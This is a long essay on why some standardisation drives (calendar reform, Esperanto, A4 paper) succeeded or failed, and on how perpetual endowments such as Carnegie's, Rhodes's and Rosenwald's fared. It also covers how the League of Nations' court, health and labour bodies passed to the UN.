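The League of Nations began studying calendar reform in 1923 and received well over a hundred schemes. Two had serious backing. Moses Cotsworth, a former railway statistician, proposed 13 months of 28 days, and George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, financed his campaign. Elisabeth Achelis, an American heiress, used her own money to promote a World Calendar with four equal quarters. Each plan divided 364 days into 52 weeks and added a day that belonged to no week, so that every date would fall on the same weekday each year.

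The extra day caused most of the trouble. For a Jew who continued to rest every seventh day, the Sabbath would move to the calendar's Friday after the first extra day and to its Thursday after the next. Jewish and Seventh-day Adventist groups campaigned hard against the plans. A League conference declined to adopt either plan in October 1931, and the League dropped the subject in 1937. Kodak was able to use Cotsworth's calendar for its internal accounts from 1928 until 1989 because a single company could make all its departments change together.

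Governments in this period were willing to change calendars if the new one was already widely used. Soviet Russia adopted the Gregorian calendar in 1918 and Greece did so in 1923, though both had to skip 13 days and faced religious objections. Their trading partners already used it, whereas the first country to adopt Achelis's calendar would have been alone in using it.

Esperanto, which Ludwik Zamenhof published in 1887, had no patron as rich as Carnegie or Eastman. Clubs and a membership association founded in 1908 paid for most of the campaign. In the early 1920s a group of delegations to the League of Nations, including those of China, Persia and Brazil, wanted it to encourage schools to teach the language. The League's secretariat wrote a fairly sympathetic report in 1922. French had long been the main language of diplomacy, and France resisted strongly. Its education minister barred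 Esperanto from state schools that year. In 1923 the League's committee on intellectual cooperation declined to recommend an artificial language.

People who learned Esperanto could still use French, but learning it took months of study at a time when hardly any officials or traders used the language and the League of Nations already worked in French and English. Esperanto survives as a second language for enthusiasts, who still hold world congresses.

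### How well the threshold fits

| Effort | Already in use | Who could move many users at once | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOS | CQD, mainly on Marconi ships | Governments, through radio licences | Main signal until 1999 |
| Electrical terms | National terms in a young industry | National technical committees | IEC still operates |
| German paper sizes | Many competing formats | Government offices and the railway | Used in most countries |
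| Simplified spelling | One spelling for most words | Nobody | Board closed in 1920 |
| New calendar | Gregorian calendar | Governments acting together | League dropped it in 1937 |
| Esperanto | French and English | Governments acting together | League declined in 1923 |

The three successes faced weak or divided competition, while the three failures faced a standard that nearly everyone concerned already used. The model predicts this pattern, but six well-known cases are a weak test, because nobody measured the benefits and costs in advance and it is easy to choose numbers afterwards that fit the outcomes.

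Britain's move to A4 is a harder test of the model, because its offices already used foolscap and quarto. They still switched, so a government can overcome an established standard, at least when people are using up their paper and replacing their machines anyway. Russia's and Greece's calendar changes also support the model, because switching was about as burdensome as under the League's plans, but people could expect to share the new calendar with far more users.

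The Soviet Union's experiments with the week show the limits of ordering everyone to change. In 1929 it began to give workers one day off in five, with different groups resting on different days so that factories could run continuously. Husbands and wives often had different days off. The government introduced a common rest day every sixth day in 1931 and restored the seven-day week in 1940. It could push *p* close to 100% among its workers, but the new standard still failed because it was worth less to them than the one it replaced. If the new benefit is negative, switching isn't worthwhile however many other people switch, and the same reasoning applies to observant Jews and the League's calendar.

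### A standard that lasted and serves its users badly

Americans still use Letter paper, which measures 216 × 279 mm. Its origin is obscure, but Kuhn traces it to a 1921 printing industry committee that apparently wanted to reduce the number of sizes in stock without changing existing machines much. There is no sign that anyone tested whether it was a good size for letters, or meant it to last for generations. So although it has lasted as well as most deliberate efforts to shape the future, it doesn't count as one.

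The American sizes alternate between two shapes, so enlarging a page to the next size leaves an empty margin. Documents laid out for A4 can lose text or change page numbers when someone prints them on Letter. Kuhn openly campaigns for A4 and may overstate how much trouble this incompatibility causes.

The US government followed other offices in switching to Letter paper. In 1921 it adopted a slightly smaller sheet for its own letterheads, while most other offices went on to use Letter. The government gave up its own size in 1980, which is the reverse of Kuhn's rule that businesses follow governments.

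By Kuhn's estimate, about 95% of the world's people use A4, far above any threshold in the workshop example. Nearly all American printers and copiers can already handle it, so switching would cost little. But an office in Ohio exchanges most of its paper with other American offices, and it expects almost none of them to switch.

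## Endowments that outlive their founders

Andrew Carnegie paid for the simplified spelling campaign with annual gifts, and it ended soon after he died. He gave his peace endowment its capital at the start, and it is still operating. An endowment can keep paying its staff from its investments even if nobody else would fund it. Its survival doesn't show that the staff still do what the founder wanted, or that the money did more good than it would have if spent sooner.

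### How a fund can last forever

English and American law long stopped people from tying up property for their descendants indefinitely, but made an exception for charity. Brody explains in *Charitable Endowments and the Democratization of Dynasty* that trustees of a charitable trust must follow the donor's stated purpose for as long as the donor specified, even forever. If the purpose becomes impossible, a court can alter it under a doctrine called cy pres, from the French for "as near as possible". Judges usually alter as little as they can. Once American donors have handed over their money, they traditionally can't change their conditions or sue to enforce them, so enforcement is left to the state's attorney general.

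Benjamin Franklin left money to Boston and Philadelphia to help young craftsmen who had finished an apprenticeship. Courts upheld his plan to let the funds build up for a very long time. But apprenticeships died out, and the trustees had to return to court repeatedly to loosen restrictions that kept the money idle.

A permanent fund also needs a way to replace the people who run it. Carnegie named the first trustees of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and let them fill vacancies themselves. Its by-laws, as printed in 1919, provided for 28 trustees with no fixed terms. A new trustee normally needed a written nomination 20 days ahead and the votes of two-thirds of the trustees present. Trustees who missed three annual meetings in a row lost their seats. By 1919, five trustees had died and three others had left.

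A board like this is hard for outsiders to take over, and just as hard for them to correct, because no government, customer or member has a vote. Trustees tend to choose new trustees they agree with, and within a few decades nobody on the board has met the founder.

### What inflation does to $10 million

Carnegie gave $10 million in bonds paying 5%, or $500,000 a year. The trustees spent about $3.2 million in their first eight financial years, including $184,000 on buildings and land for a headquarters, so they stayed within that income.

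If they had kept the capital in 5% bonds, replaced each bond as it matured and spent all the interest, the fund would still hold $10 million and earn $500,000 a year. But American consumer prices roughly doubled between 1910 and 1920, so the interest would have lost about half its buying power within a decade. Carnegie Corporation of New York equates $480 million in 1901 with more than $14 billion in 2019, which implies that prices rose about 29-fold. From 1910 to 2019, prices rose about 27-fold, so the $500,000 would have bought in 2019 what about $18,500 bought in 1910. That is a little over half of what the endowment spent on its secretary's office and general administration in 1911.

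To prevent this, the trustees would have had to save much of the interest. Prices rose by about 3% a year on average, so a 5% bond earned about 2% after inflation. Keeping the fund's value steady would have meant reinvesting $300,000 of the first year's interest and spending only $200,000. More generally,

real value after *t* years = starting value × (1 + real return − payout)^*t*

where the real return is what the investments earn after inflation and the payout is the share of the fund spent each year. If the real return is 5%, a fund that pays out 5% keeps its value. One that pays out 7% loses about 64% of it in 50 years.

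Carnegie's letter let his trustees sell the bonds and reinvest the money. In the United States, it limited their investments no more tightly than New York limited those of savings banks or insurers. His British foundations had less freedom. William Thomson, Carnegie's great-grandson, wrote in the letters collected by Carnegie Corporation of New York that restrictive investment rules were the main reason their endowments grew less than the American ones.

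In 1914, Carnegie gave $2 million to one of his smaller funds, the Church Peace Union, now the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs. Adjusted for inflation, that gift would be about $64 million at the end of 2025. The council had total assets of $57.7 million on that date (Carnegie Council, 2026), about nine-tenths of the gift's original value after 111 years of spending, although later donations may have helped.

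A 1969 tax law also set a minimum payout for American private foundations, at first 6% and, since 1976, 5%. Mintz and Hagle's *Perpetuity or Bust* cites a study by the consultants DeMarche Associates that compared hypothetical payouts between 1950 and 1998. After 19 years, a fund that paid out 5% was giving more each year than one that paid out 6%.

Much of this result is arithmetic. If two funds start at the same size, earn the same return and pay out at the start of each year, the one paying 5% gives more than the one paying 6% from the 19th year onwards, whatever the return is, because 0.05 × 0.95^*t* first exceeds 0.06 × 0.94^*t* when *t* is 18. Its total giving takes much longer to catch up. If the return is just enough to sustain a 5% payout, the 6% fund stays ahead in total for 36 years.

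### The peace endowment goes to war

In a letter of December 1910, Carnegie told the trustees to use the income to "hasten the abolition of international war" and gave them "the widest discretion" over how. They chose scholarship and publicity. They published an inquiry into the Balkan Wars, supplied their more technical books free to 693 libraries and planned an academy of international law in The Hague. The First World War broke out two months before the academy was due to open. The executive committee also held back a finished study of many countries' armaments because it thought it unwise to publish in wartime.

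The United States declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917. Thirteen days later the trustees of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace resolved unanimously that the most effective way to promote lasting peace was to fight "to final victory for democracy". They offered the government the endowment's international law division, which then worked almost entirely for the State Department. They also lent one of the endowment's three headquarters buildings to the Committee on Public Information, the government's wartime propaganda office.

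Carnegie's letter partly supports the trustees, even though a peace foundation that houses propagandists looks like a plain case of drift. The letter set the goal and left the means to the trustees. In November 1917 the executive committee argued that peace required Germany's defeat, because nothing else would break its faith in its own military power. Carnegie was still alive, and the previous winter he had urged President Wilson to declare war. But his letter also condemned war because it decides "not in favor of the right, but always of the strong", which is hard to reconcile with trusting a war to bring a just peace.

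The better reading is that the trustees were faithful, because they changed their method but kept their aim. But the letter constrained them little, since instructions that permitted both a library of treaties and a war effort would have permitted almost anything.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has since become a foreign policy research institute. In 2019 its president said it had more than 140 scholars in 20 countries and centres in six cities, including Beijing, Beirut and Washington. The mission statement on its *Annual Reports* page refers to strategic ideas, support for diplomacy, and training people to help countries "advance peace". Advancing peace is a much easier aim than abolishing war, because the staff can do it well even in a year when several wars begin. This is a mild form of drift. Since war has not been abolished, the trustees have never been able to use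 Carnegie's permission to move on to the next most degrading evil.

Carnegie gave the Church Peace Union different instructions. Rosenthal (2010), in *Can We Succeed Where Carnegie Failed?*, notes that its founding charter told the trustees to dissolve it once peace prevailed and give the money to the "deserving poor". They have not yet done so. Rosenthal, the organisation's president, attributes Carnegie's failure to his belief that reason alone could lift nations above power politics, and to governments' reluctance to feel accountable to large, remote institutions.

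A fund whose aim can never be completed always has a reason to exist. Brody notes that some medical donors of the period instead endowed research towards an achievable aim, a polio vaccine, on terms that let the medical college spend the capital as it wished once a vaccine existed.

### Carnegie's other foundations

Thomson reported in 2019 that all but two of the Carnegie foundations that existed when Andrew Carnegie died in 1919 were still active. Both exceptions were hero funds, which reward lifesavers. The German fund closed in 1937, under the Nazis. The French fund decided in 2011 to close and use its endowment for a Fulbright scholarship. The volume of letters covers 20 surviving institutions, and Thomson also mentions a Belgian hero fund, so at least 21 of 23 survived, or 91%. By comparison, only about 30% of the intergovernmental organisations founded between 1900 and 1940 still existed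 around 2000.

The gap probably has a lot to do with money that no government could cut off. But the 23 institutions shared a founder, so they aren't independent tests, and some needed rescuing. The American hero fund set up a committee, with money from Carnegie Corporation, to prevent further closures among the European hero funds. The Italian fund works from an office provided by the interior ministry and has planned to ask banks for sponsorship. Carnegie Hall in New York narrowly escaped demolition before the city bought it in 1960. Thomson was also writing a tribute, so "active" may be a generous description of some of the institutions.

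Carnegie's pension scheme for college teachers failed, and no investment policy could easily have saved it. In 1905 he gave $10 million for pensions that required no contributions from teachers or colleges. Every new professor added to the claims on the fund without adding to its capital, and the scheme soon proved unsustainable. In 1918 Carnegie Corporation put $1 million into an insurer, now called TIAA, that teachers and their employers paid into. By the end of its first century TIAA had 5 million individual clients. The Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching, which had run the original scheme, turned to improving schools and colleges.

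### How tightly founders tied their trustees

Carnegie gave his largest foundation the loosest instructions. In *Deed of Gift*, Carnegie (1911) assigned $25 million to found Carnegie Corporation, and he later raised its endowment to $135 million. Its purpose was to advance and spread knowledge and understanding, and he told the trustees to rely on their own judgement as conditions changed. In 1925, Simon Guggenheim gave similar freedom to the trustees of the foundation he named after his son. In a letter that Brody reprints, he told them that if they one day thought it wisest to disregard his policies, they would "conform best to my wishes by using your own good judgment".

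Carnegie Corporation's trustees used this freedom to fund very different projects, both of which fitted the mandate. Around 1930 they paid for an inquiry into white poverty in South Africa, and many historians think the inquiry helped prepare the ground for apartheid. In 1938 they brought in the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal to study race relations in the United States. Opponents of segregation made heavy use of his 1944 book, and the Supreme Court cited it in its 1954 ruling against segregated schools.

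Cecil Rhodes, a diamond magnate who led British expansion in southern Africa, had a much more definite political aim. When he died in 1902, he left money for young men from the British colonies, the United States and Germany to study at Oxford. He hoped they would strengthen the empire and bring the English-speaking peoples closer together. His will said that race should not disqualify anyone, but it reserved places for particular South African schools that admitted only white boys.

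The Rhodes Trust still sends students to Oxford, but its purpose has changed almost completely. Women could apply from 1977, after a law against sex discrimination let the trustees change the terms. In 2002 the trust joined Nelson Mandela in creating a foundation for young African leaders, and in 2018 it opened some scholarships to applicants from anywhere in the world. This is the clearest departure from a founder's purpose among the funds discussed here, and few people would want the trustees to reverse it.

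Albert Barnes, who made his fortune from an antiseptic, tried to prevent any change to his foundation. He set it up outside Philadelphia in 1922 to teach people to look at art, using his own collection of Renoirs, Cézannes and Matisses. After his death nobody was to lend, sell or even rearrange the pictures. He also limited the trustees largely to investing in safe bonds. He died in 1951, and inflation then eroded his endowment roughly as much as it would have eroded Carnegie's if Carnegie's trustees had kept their bonds. Lawsuits used up more of the money.

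In 2002 the Barnes trustees asked a Pennsylvania court to let them move the collection to the centre of Philadelphia. Three other foundations had promised to help raise $150 million if it moved. The judge agreed in December 2004. The state's attorney general, the official best placed to defend Barnes's wishes, had supported the move. The new building opened in 2012, and its galleries reproduce the old rooms, with each picture in the position Barnes chose. His strict terms delayed the move, but they also helped deplete the money that might have made it unnecessary.

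The Ford Foundation is a common but poor example of drift, because its staff departed from the views of a founder's grandson while still making grants within the purposes the founders had written down. Henry Ford and his son Edsel founded it in 1936 for scientific, educational and charitable purposes. Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, resigned from the board in December 1976, complaining that the staff seemed to forget that the foundation owed its existence to business. The Atlantic quotes him calling philanthropy a "creature of capitalism". He could do little except resign, because the family no longer controlled the board and the founding documents did not require anyone to defend capitalism.

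Broad terms helped trustees keep a fund going, but made it nearly impossible to tell whether they had followed the founder's wishes. Barnes's terms were precise enough for anyone to see when the trustees broke them, which is partly why the dispute was so bitter.

### Rosenwald's case against permanent funds

Julius Rosenwald, who made his money at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, thought founders should not try to set up lasting endowments. In April 1928 he told the trustees of the Julius Rosenwald Fund to spend everything, including the capital, within 25 years of his death. The Fund then had $20 million and was one of the ten largest American foundations. Rosenwald and the Fund's president, Edwin Embree, also limited all other trustees to six consecutive years, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald's Crusade*, by Rosenwald's grandson and biographer Peter Ascoli.

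In two magazine articles in 1929, Rosenwald argued that donors can't predict what later generations will need. For example, Bryan Mullanphy had left money to help travellers stranded in St. Louis on their way west by covered wagon. After the railways came, thousands of dollars sat unused because the terms allowed no other purpose. Rosenwald also thought that trustees of large funds hoard, often adding surplus income to the capital, and that organisations without an end date become bureaucratic. He objected to using the fortunes of his day to interfere in the affairs of people living 500 or 1,000 years later. He wrote, in an article quoted in JTA's *J. D. B. News Letter*, that philanthropic money should be like the manna in the Bible, which melted at the end of each day.

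He suggested a milder rule to other donors than the one he set for himself: trustees could spend up to 5 or 10% of the capital in any year, on top of the income. A fund that spent 5% of its remaining capital every year would still have half its original capital after about 14 years.

A. Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard, replied that he was less sure than Rosenwald that later generations would be generous. Another correspondent, Bernhard Osterlonk, pointed out that many donors want a monument to themselves, and that good arguments would have little effect on them. Osterlonk was largely right. George Eastman of Kodak and a few other rich men loosened the terms of their gifts, but Ascoli concludes that Rosenwald's campaign had little impact. In 1969 the US Senate rejected a proposal to limit foundations to 25 years.

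Spending a foundation's entire endowment and then closing it has recently become more popular. Mintz and Hagle cite research showing that the share of family foundations doing this rose from 9% to 13% in five years. Bill Gates announced in May 2025 that his foundation would close in 2045. But about 70% of foundations are still permanent.

Rosenwald died in January 1932, while his Fund was losing most of its value. All its assets were in Sears shares, which fell from $190 before the end of October 1929 to $10 in June 1932, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rosenwald Fund a Precursor of the Gates Foundation*. The Fund stopped building schools that year, but it survived and went on to support Black writers, artists and scholars, including Ralph Ellison while he wrote *Invisible Man*. The trustees closed it in 1948, about nine years before the deadline.

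### What the Rosenwald schools achieved

Booker T. Washington, head of the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, persuaded Rosenwald to help build schools for Black children in the rural South. White officials controlled the school budgets, and many Black pupils sat in sheds without desks or blackboards. The first six schools opened near Tuskegee around 1913–14, and by 1932 there were almost 5,000, with room for about 36% of the South's rural Black school-age children.

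Rosenwald paid only part of the cost of each school. Each community had to raise at least as much as he gave, and his share fell from about 25% for the earliest schools to 10–15% in the last years. In total, the Fund contributed $4.7 million of $28.4 million. Black residents gave a similar amount, and public authorities paid most of the rest. The schools also had to join the public system, so that the authorities would pay for teachers and upkeep. All the schools could therefore stay open after the Fund closed.

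Aaronson and Mazumder (2009), in *The Impact of Rosenwald Schools on Black Achievement*, measured what the schools did for their pupils. They matched the Fund's index cards, one for each building project, with census returns and the records of men who joined the army in the Second World War. For each county and year of birth they estimated how many places there had been:

exposure = average, over ages 7 to 13, of (Rosenwald teachers × 45) / (rural Black children aged 7–17)

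The figure of 45 was a typical class size at the time. An exposure of 1 means there was a place for every rural Black child in the county, and 0 means there were no places.

Aaronson and Mazumder compared children born in different years in the same county, whose exposure differed only because of when the schools opened. Comparing counties with and without schools would have been misleading, because communities keener on schooling may have been more likely to raise the money. They then subtracted any change among rural white children, to remove the effects of events such as a good harvest. Finally, they subtracted the change in the gap between Black and white children in towns, where the Fund built very few schools. Any other explanation for the results would have to be something that helped only rural Black children, in the same counties and at the same time as the new schools.

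| Outcome for rural Black pupils | Estimated effect of a place for every child |
|---|---|
| Attending school | About 12 percentage points more, relative to rural whites |
| Able to read and write | Almost 25 points more, relative to rural whites |
| Years of schooling (men) | 1.2 more |
| Some high school (men) | 17 points more |
| Army test score (men) | 0.2 to 0.45 standard deviations higher |
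| Height (men) | No effect |

Height is a check because a school can do little to change the height of a child who is already seven. If the men from well-served counties had also been taller, something other than schools would probably have affected them. The estimated improvement is large relative to the gap in army test scores between Black and white recruits, which was about 1.1 standard deviations.

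The schools never had room for every child in any age group, so the actual gains were smaller. Average exposure rose from 0.01 for children born in 1905–09 to 0.36 for those born in 1925. Full exposure added about 1.3 years of schooling, based on the average of several estimates, so the increase implies 0.46 extra years. Over the same period, the schooling gap between Black and white men born in the South shrank by 1.2 years, from 3.0 to 1.8. The schools therefore account for nearly 40% of that narrowing.

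The schooling result is the strongest, because it hardly changes when Aaronson and Mazumder use the 1940 census, which doesn't depend on who joined the army. The test-score result is less certain, because the scores come from a few weeks of recruitment in 1943. In a separate comparison of counties on either side of Alabama's borders, where the location of the early schools owed more to chance, attendance rose by 5.1 points, but with a standard error of 3.2 that could be luck. The estimate for children aged 9 to 17 is more convincing, at 7.6 points with a standard error of 3.5.

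Aaronson and Mazumder also estimate that the programme earned a real return of 7 to 9% a year, compared with about 5% on US government bonds between 1919 and 1932. They count the full cost, including teachers' pay and the wages pupils gave up to attend school. But they assume that each extra year of schooling raised earnings by 5 or 7%. By 1940 the former pupils had made no headway in clerical, sales or skilled craft jobs, which employers largely closed to Black workers, so the return might have been lower for those who stayed in the South. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out benefits such as better health.

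### The case for keeping the money

Mintz and Hagle collect the arguments for and against permanent foundations. Mintz is the chief lawyer of the MacArthur Foundation, which is permanent, but he and Hagle recommend only that each foundation be free to choose. The best argument for permanence is that future problems may be worse than today's, or of kinds that don't exist yet, and the people who face them may have no rich donor to help them. There may also be too few good organisations to use the money if every foundation spends quickly. In a slump, a fund that sells shares to keep up its grants has trouble recovering, since a share that has halved must double to regain its value.

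Critics of permanence reply that grants do the most good in a slump, and that there will be billionaires in the future too. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Annual Report FY2024–2025* (2025) says that many of its grantees lost federal money in 2025 and that some had to close. MacArthur responded to the cuts by raising its payout to at least 6% for two years. A permanent foundation can do this without risking its survival, since one that shrinks from $8 billion to $5 billion is still very large.

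A foundation that invests its money now can make larger grants later. At a real return of 5%, a dollar grows to about $3.40 in 25 years, so waiting does more good as long as a dollar's worth of grants will then achieve at least 30% of what it achieves now. The benefits of good grants also grow, however. If the Rosenwald schools really earned 7 to 9%, spending on them early was a better investment than bonds, but few foundations find an opportunity that good.

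Several of the Carnegie foundations found useful new work after their first plans failed, which weakens Rosenwald's claim that permanent funds almost inevitably decay. His argument that founders can't predict future needs is stronger. Permanent funds that stayed useful usually did so because their trustees could depart from the founder's plans, so permanence is a poor way for a founder to control the distant future.

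Rosenwald's deadline for closing his Fund had a drawback for his own cause. The Fund closed six years before the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools, and civil rights groups could have used its money in the struggle that followed. But a child who started at a Rosenwald school in 1925, aged seven, was about 36 when the court ruled. Money saved until then could have paid for lawyers, though too late for that child's schooling.

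## How working parts of the League of Nations outlived it

The League of Nations had no endowment and relied on annual payments from its members, and by the late 1930s several of the strongest had left. Its main stated purpose was to keep the peace, and it failed to prevent a second world war. But people in Geneva and The Hague still do much of the work that its court, health officials and labour organisation began.

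### How the League was supposed to stop a war

Every member had one vote in the Assembly, which was mainly a forum for debate. The smaller Council dealt with disputes. Britain, France, Italy and Japan had permanent seats on it, and other states took turns. Most important decisions in either body had to be unanimous. Maiolo and Robson count 62 states that belonged to the League at some point.

Under Article 16 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, members promised to cut off all trade and financial dealings at once with any member that went to war without first trying to settle the dispute peacefully. The Council could recommend military action but couldn't order it. In 1921 the Assembly weakened even the trade promise by adopting guidelines that let each member decide for itself whether anyone had broken the Covenant.

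Sanctions like these are a form of restraint agreement. Every member is safer if the threat of an embargo deters invasions, but each one does better by continuing to trade while the others stop. In March 1920 the treaty containing the Covenant fell seven votes short of the two-thirds it needed in the US Senate. The United States stayed out of the League, which added to the problem because any country that joined an embargo risked losing its customers to American firms.

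### How sanctions failed in Ethiopia

In December 1934 Italian and Ethiopian troops clashed at Wal Wal, an oasis inside Ethiopia that Italy had occupied. Ethiopia, a League member, appealed to the League in January 1935. The League's Council left the dispute to negotiation and arbitration for most of that year, while Italy shipped an army through the Suez Canal to its colonies bordering Ethiopia.

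Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Four days later, every other Council member agreed that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant. Italy couldn't block the finding, because the votes of the parties to a dispute didn't count. Within days, 50 of the League's 54 members had accepted it. Sanctions began on 18 November. Members stopped lending to Italy, buying its goods, and selling it arms and certain war materials.

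The League's ban on exports to Italy covered rubber, tin and mules, but not oil, coal or steel. Members left these out partly because Italy could buy them from countries outside the League. In February 1936 a League committee concluded that an oil embargo could work within about three and a half months if the United States did not raise its oil sales to Italy above their normal level, but members never imposed one. Britain also let Italian troopships keep using the Suez Canal.

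Britain and France wanted Mussolini's help against Germany, and Britain feared having to fight the Italian navy almost alone. In December 1935 their foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, secretly agreed to offer Italy a large part of Ethiopia and economic control over much of the rest. French newspapers revealed the plan and Hoare resigned. In March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, which made France still less willing to lose Italy as an ally. Italian troops took Addis Ababa on 5 May. League members lifted their sanctions on Italy in July, but Italy still left the League the next year.

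Conflicting interests among the great powers explain the League's failure better than the unanimity rule, which people often blame. The American lawyer Charles Fenwick, quoted by the legal scholar Nigel White, wrote at the time that the League lacked "sufficient corporate unity to overcome the conflicts of nationalistic interest" among these powers. The unanimity rule partly explains the failure over Manchuria, where Japan's lone vote in October 1931 defeated a Council resolution telling it to withdraw its troops. It doesn't explain the failure over Ethiopia, where the Council condemned Italy's attack in four days. American membership might have made an oil embargo possible, but Britain and France would still have wanted Italy on their side.

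### What the United Nations took over

Neither of the two strongest states of 1945 wanted to revive the League. The United States had never joined it, and the League had expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for attacking Finland. The political scientist Patrick Cottrell writes in Good Authority that President Franklin Roosevelt tried to avoid Woodrow Wilson's mistakes. Roosevelt's officials started planning the United Nations during the war and sought support from both parties in Congress. They secured the backing of the great powers by giving them permanent seats on the Security Council.

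The UN General Assembly's *Transfer of Certain Functions, Activities and Assets of the League of Nations*, adopted in February 1946, reserved the UN's right to refuse any of the League's tasks. Governments readily agreed that the UN would keep the original texts of treaties and record new signatures, since an interruption would have inconvenienced everyone. They also told the UN's Economic and Social Council to continue the League's economic, health and drug-control work provisionally, before anyone had decided who should do it permanently. But the UN would consider taking over the League's powers under political treaties only if the parties asked.

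| Part of the League | Successor | What passed across |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | United Nations | The Geneva headquarters, library, archives, custody of treaties and some staff |
| Permanent Court of International Justice | International Court of Justice | Most of the statute, the archives and the premises in the Peace Palace |
| Health Organisation | World Health Organization (WHO) | Disease reporting, including a weekly bulletin that the WHO still publishes |
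| Institute of Intellectual Cooperation | UNESCO | The institute's property, library and archives in Paris |
| Mandates system | UN trusteeship system | Ten territories, each under a new agreement |

The staff had no right to move with their work. The UN's Secretary-General could hire whichever of the experienced officials he wanted.

The League's court, which opened in 1922, was separate from the older Permanent Court of Arbitration, although both sat in the Peace Palace. It gave judgment in 29 disputes between states and issued 27 advisory opinions. The UN's founders replaced it with a new court, whose statute they based on the old one, and added two clauses that preserved much of the old court's authority. The first sent disputes to the new court if a treaty in force referred them to the old one. Many treaties would otherwise have referred disputes to a court that no longer existed. Under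 the second clause, a state that had agreed in advance to let the old court judge it was bound to accept the new court for the rest of the agreement's term. The old court's last president, José Gustavo Guerrero of El Salvador, became the new court's first.

Mandates were former German and Ottoman territories that League members governed under its supervision. Each governing state had to agree to new terms before its mandates could pass to the UN. South Africa refused for South West Africa, now Namibia, which it wanted to annex. In 1950, four years after the League closed, the International Court of Justice advised that South Africa was still bound by its obligations under the mandate. South Africa ignored the opinion for decades, and Namibia became independent only in 1990. The UN body that supervised the other territories suspended its work in 1994, after the last of them, Palau, became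 independent.

Spectators outnumbered the delegates from 34 countries at the League's closing session, according to The Courier-Journal's *League of Nations dies, willing its assets to U.N.* (1946). Dungy (2025) notes in *Review of Jane Mumby's Dismantling the League of Nations* that historians know much less about how international bodies close than about how they begin.

### The labour organisation that moved to Montreal

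The International Labour Organization (ILO) left the League before the League closed, so it needed no successor. The peacemakers of 1919 created it to improve working conditions through international treaties, which it calls conventions. They feared revolution, and also that a country with decent labour laws would lose business to countries without them.

Each country sends four delegates to the ILO's annual conference: two from its government, one from its employers and one from its workers. Each delegate votes separately, so a country's employers can vote against its government. According to the encyclopedia article *The International Labour Organization (ILO)*, no other intergovernmental organisation gives private citizens the same voting rights as governments. A convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast to pass. Governments must then put it before their parliaments, but nobody can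 make them ratify it.

This arrangement gave the ILO supporters inside each country, provided the employers and unions were independent of the state. In the 1930s some were not. Fascist Italy sent workers' delegates from unions the regime controlled, and the Soviet Union sent an employers' delegate although the state was the only employer. In 1937 a Dutch delegate from the Christian trade unions complained that such governments were represented three times.

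The United States joined the ILO in 1934 but stayed out of the League. Roosevelt's officials wanted advice on social insurance and public works, and hoped international standards would stop foreign competitors from undercutting American firms that had to follow the new labour laws. The ILO's conference stated that membership brought no obligations under the League's Covenant. Four years later the ILO elected an American director, John Winant, a former governor of New Hampshire.

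After France fell in June 1940, German and Italian forces controlled nearly all the territory around Switzerland. Mayer's *The ILO during World War II* describes how Winant looked for a new base for the ILO. London was too dangerous, and the American government doubted that the Senate would grant legal immunity to staff from countries at war. Canada accepted. Winant announced the move in August, although he had failed to get the workers' group chairman to agree. About 40 officials of 18 nationalities travelled by train and bus to Lisbon, waited a month for a ship and settled in a disused chapel at McGill University in Montreal.

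By 1944 the staff had grown to 143. The ILO had also arranged for governments to pay their dues directly instead of through the League. About three-quarters of its money came from the Commonwealth, the United States, India and China. The employers had been refusing to approve its budget, but began approving it once they saw that the ILO could be useful in the war.

Mayer contrasts Winant with Joseph Avenol, the League's French secretary-general, who sympathised with the Axis powers and initially refused Princeton University's offer of a refuge. Avenol lost 85% of the League's officials. The comparison is a little unfair to the League, because the United States belonged to the ILO but not the League, and Avenol had much less money from outside occupied Europe. Some of his economists did later go to Princeton, and Cottrell credits them with helping to shape the postwar financial system.

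In May 1944 the ILO's conference met in Philadelphia and unanimously adopted a new declaration of its aims. Its best-known lines are "labour is not a commodity" and "poverty anywhere constitutes a danger to prosperity everywhere". The original constitution had concentrated on conditions at work, such as hours, wages and child labour. The declaration added full employment and social security, and gave the ILO the task of examining international economic policy. Phelan, who had succeeded Winant as head of the ILO and helped draft the declaration, recalls in *President Roosevelt and the Declaration of Philadelphia* that Roosevelt called it fit to stand beside the Declaration of Independence.

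The new aims mostly extended the old ones, since the founders had already written in 1919 that lasting peace depended on social justice. But the ILO never got much influence over economic policy. Two months after the Philadelphia conference, governments met at Bretton Woods and gave much of that field to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The Soviet Union, which disliked giving votes to employers and independent unions, opposed a place for the ILO in the UN system, but the ILO still became the UN's first specialised agency in 1946.

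### A bank that governments voted to close

The governments at Bretton Woods also recommended closing the Bank for International Settlements "at the earliest possible moment". The bank was not part of the League, but it had a similar problem. Its original job of handling German reparations had ended in 1932, and its wartime conduct had made it enemies. In March 1939, after Germany occupied Prague, the bank carried out an order to move about 23 tonnes of Czechoslovak gold to the German central bank's account. During the war it kept accepting German interest payments in gold, some of which turned out to be looted.

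The American Treasury wanted to close the bank, but European central bankers wanted to keep it because they used it to make payments and to talk privately. The conference could only recommend closure. Under the bank's statutes, closing it required a three-quarters majority at its own general meeting, where the central banks voted. The bank also funded itself from its earnings, so no finance ministry could close it by withholding dues.

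In 1948 the Bank for International Settlements returned 3.7 tonnes of looted gold, and governments dropped the idea of closing it. By then it was handling payments between European countries that were short of dollars. From 1950 to 1958 it ran the accounts of the European Payments Union, which let 18 countries offset what they owed one another. It now holds reserves for central banks, collects financial statistics and hosts the Basel Committee, which since 1974 has worked on common rules for how much capital banks must hold. The Federal Reserve did not take up its seats on the bank's board until 1994.

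### What survival means if the League served the great powers

Maiolo and Robson deny that the League failed, because they think its real purpose was to keep the victorious powers in control. In their view, the UN inherited much of the hierarchy that the League had protected, with Britain, France and the United States at the top. People living in the mandates could petition the League but rarely gained anything by it. The United States had influence without being a member. Private organisations, chiefly the Rockefeller Foundation and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave League bodies at least $5.5 million, and another $10 million went to education and research.

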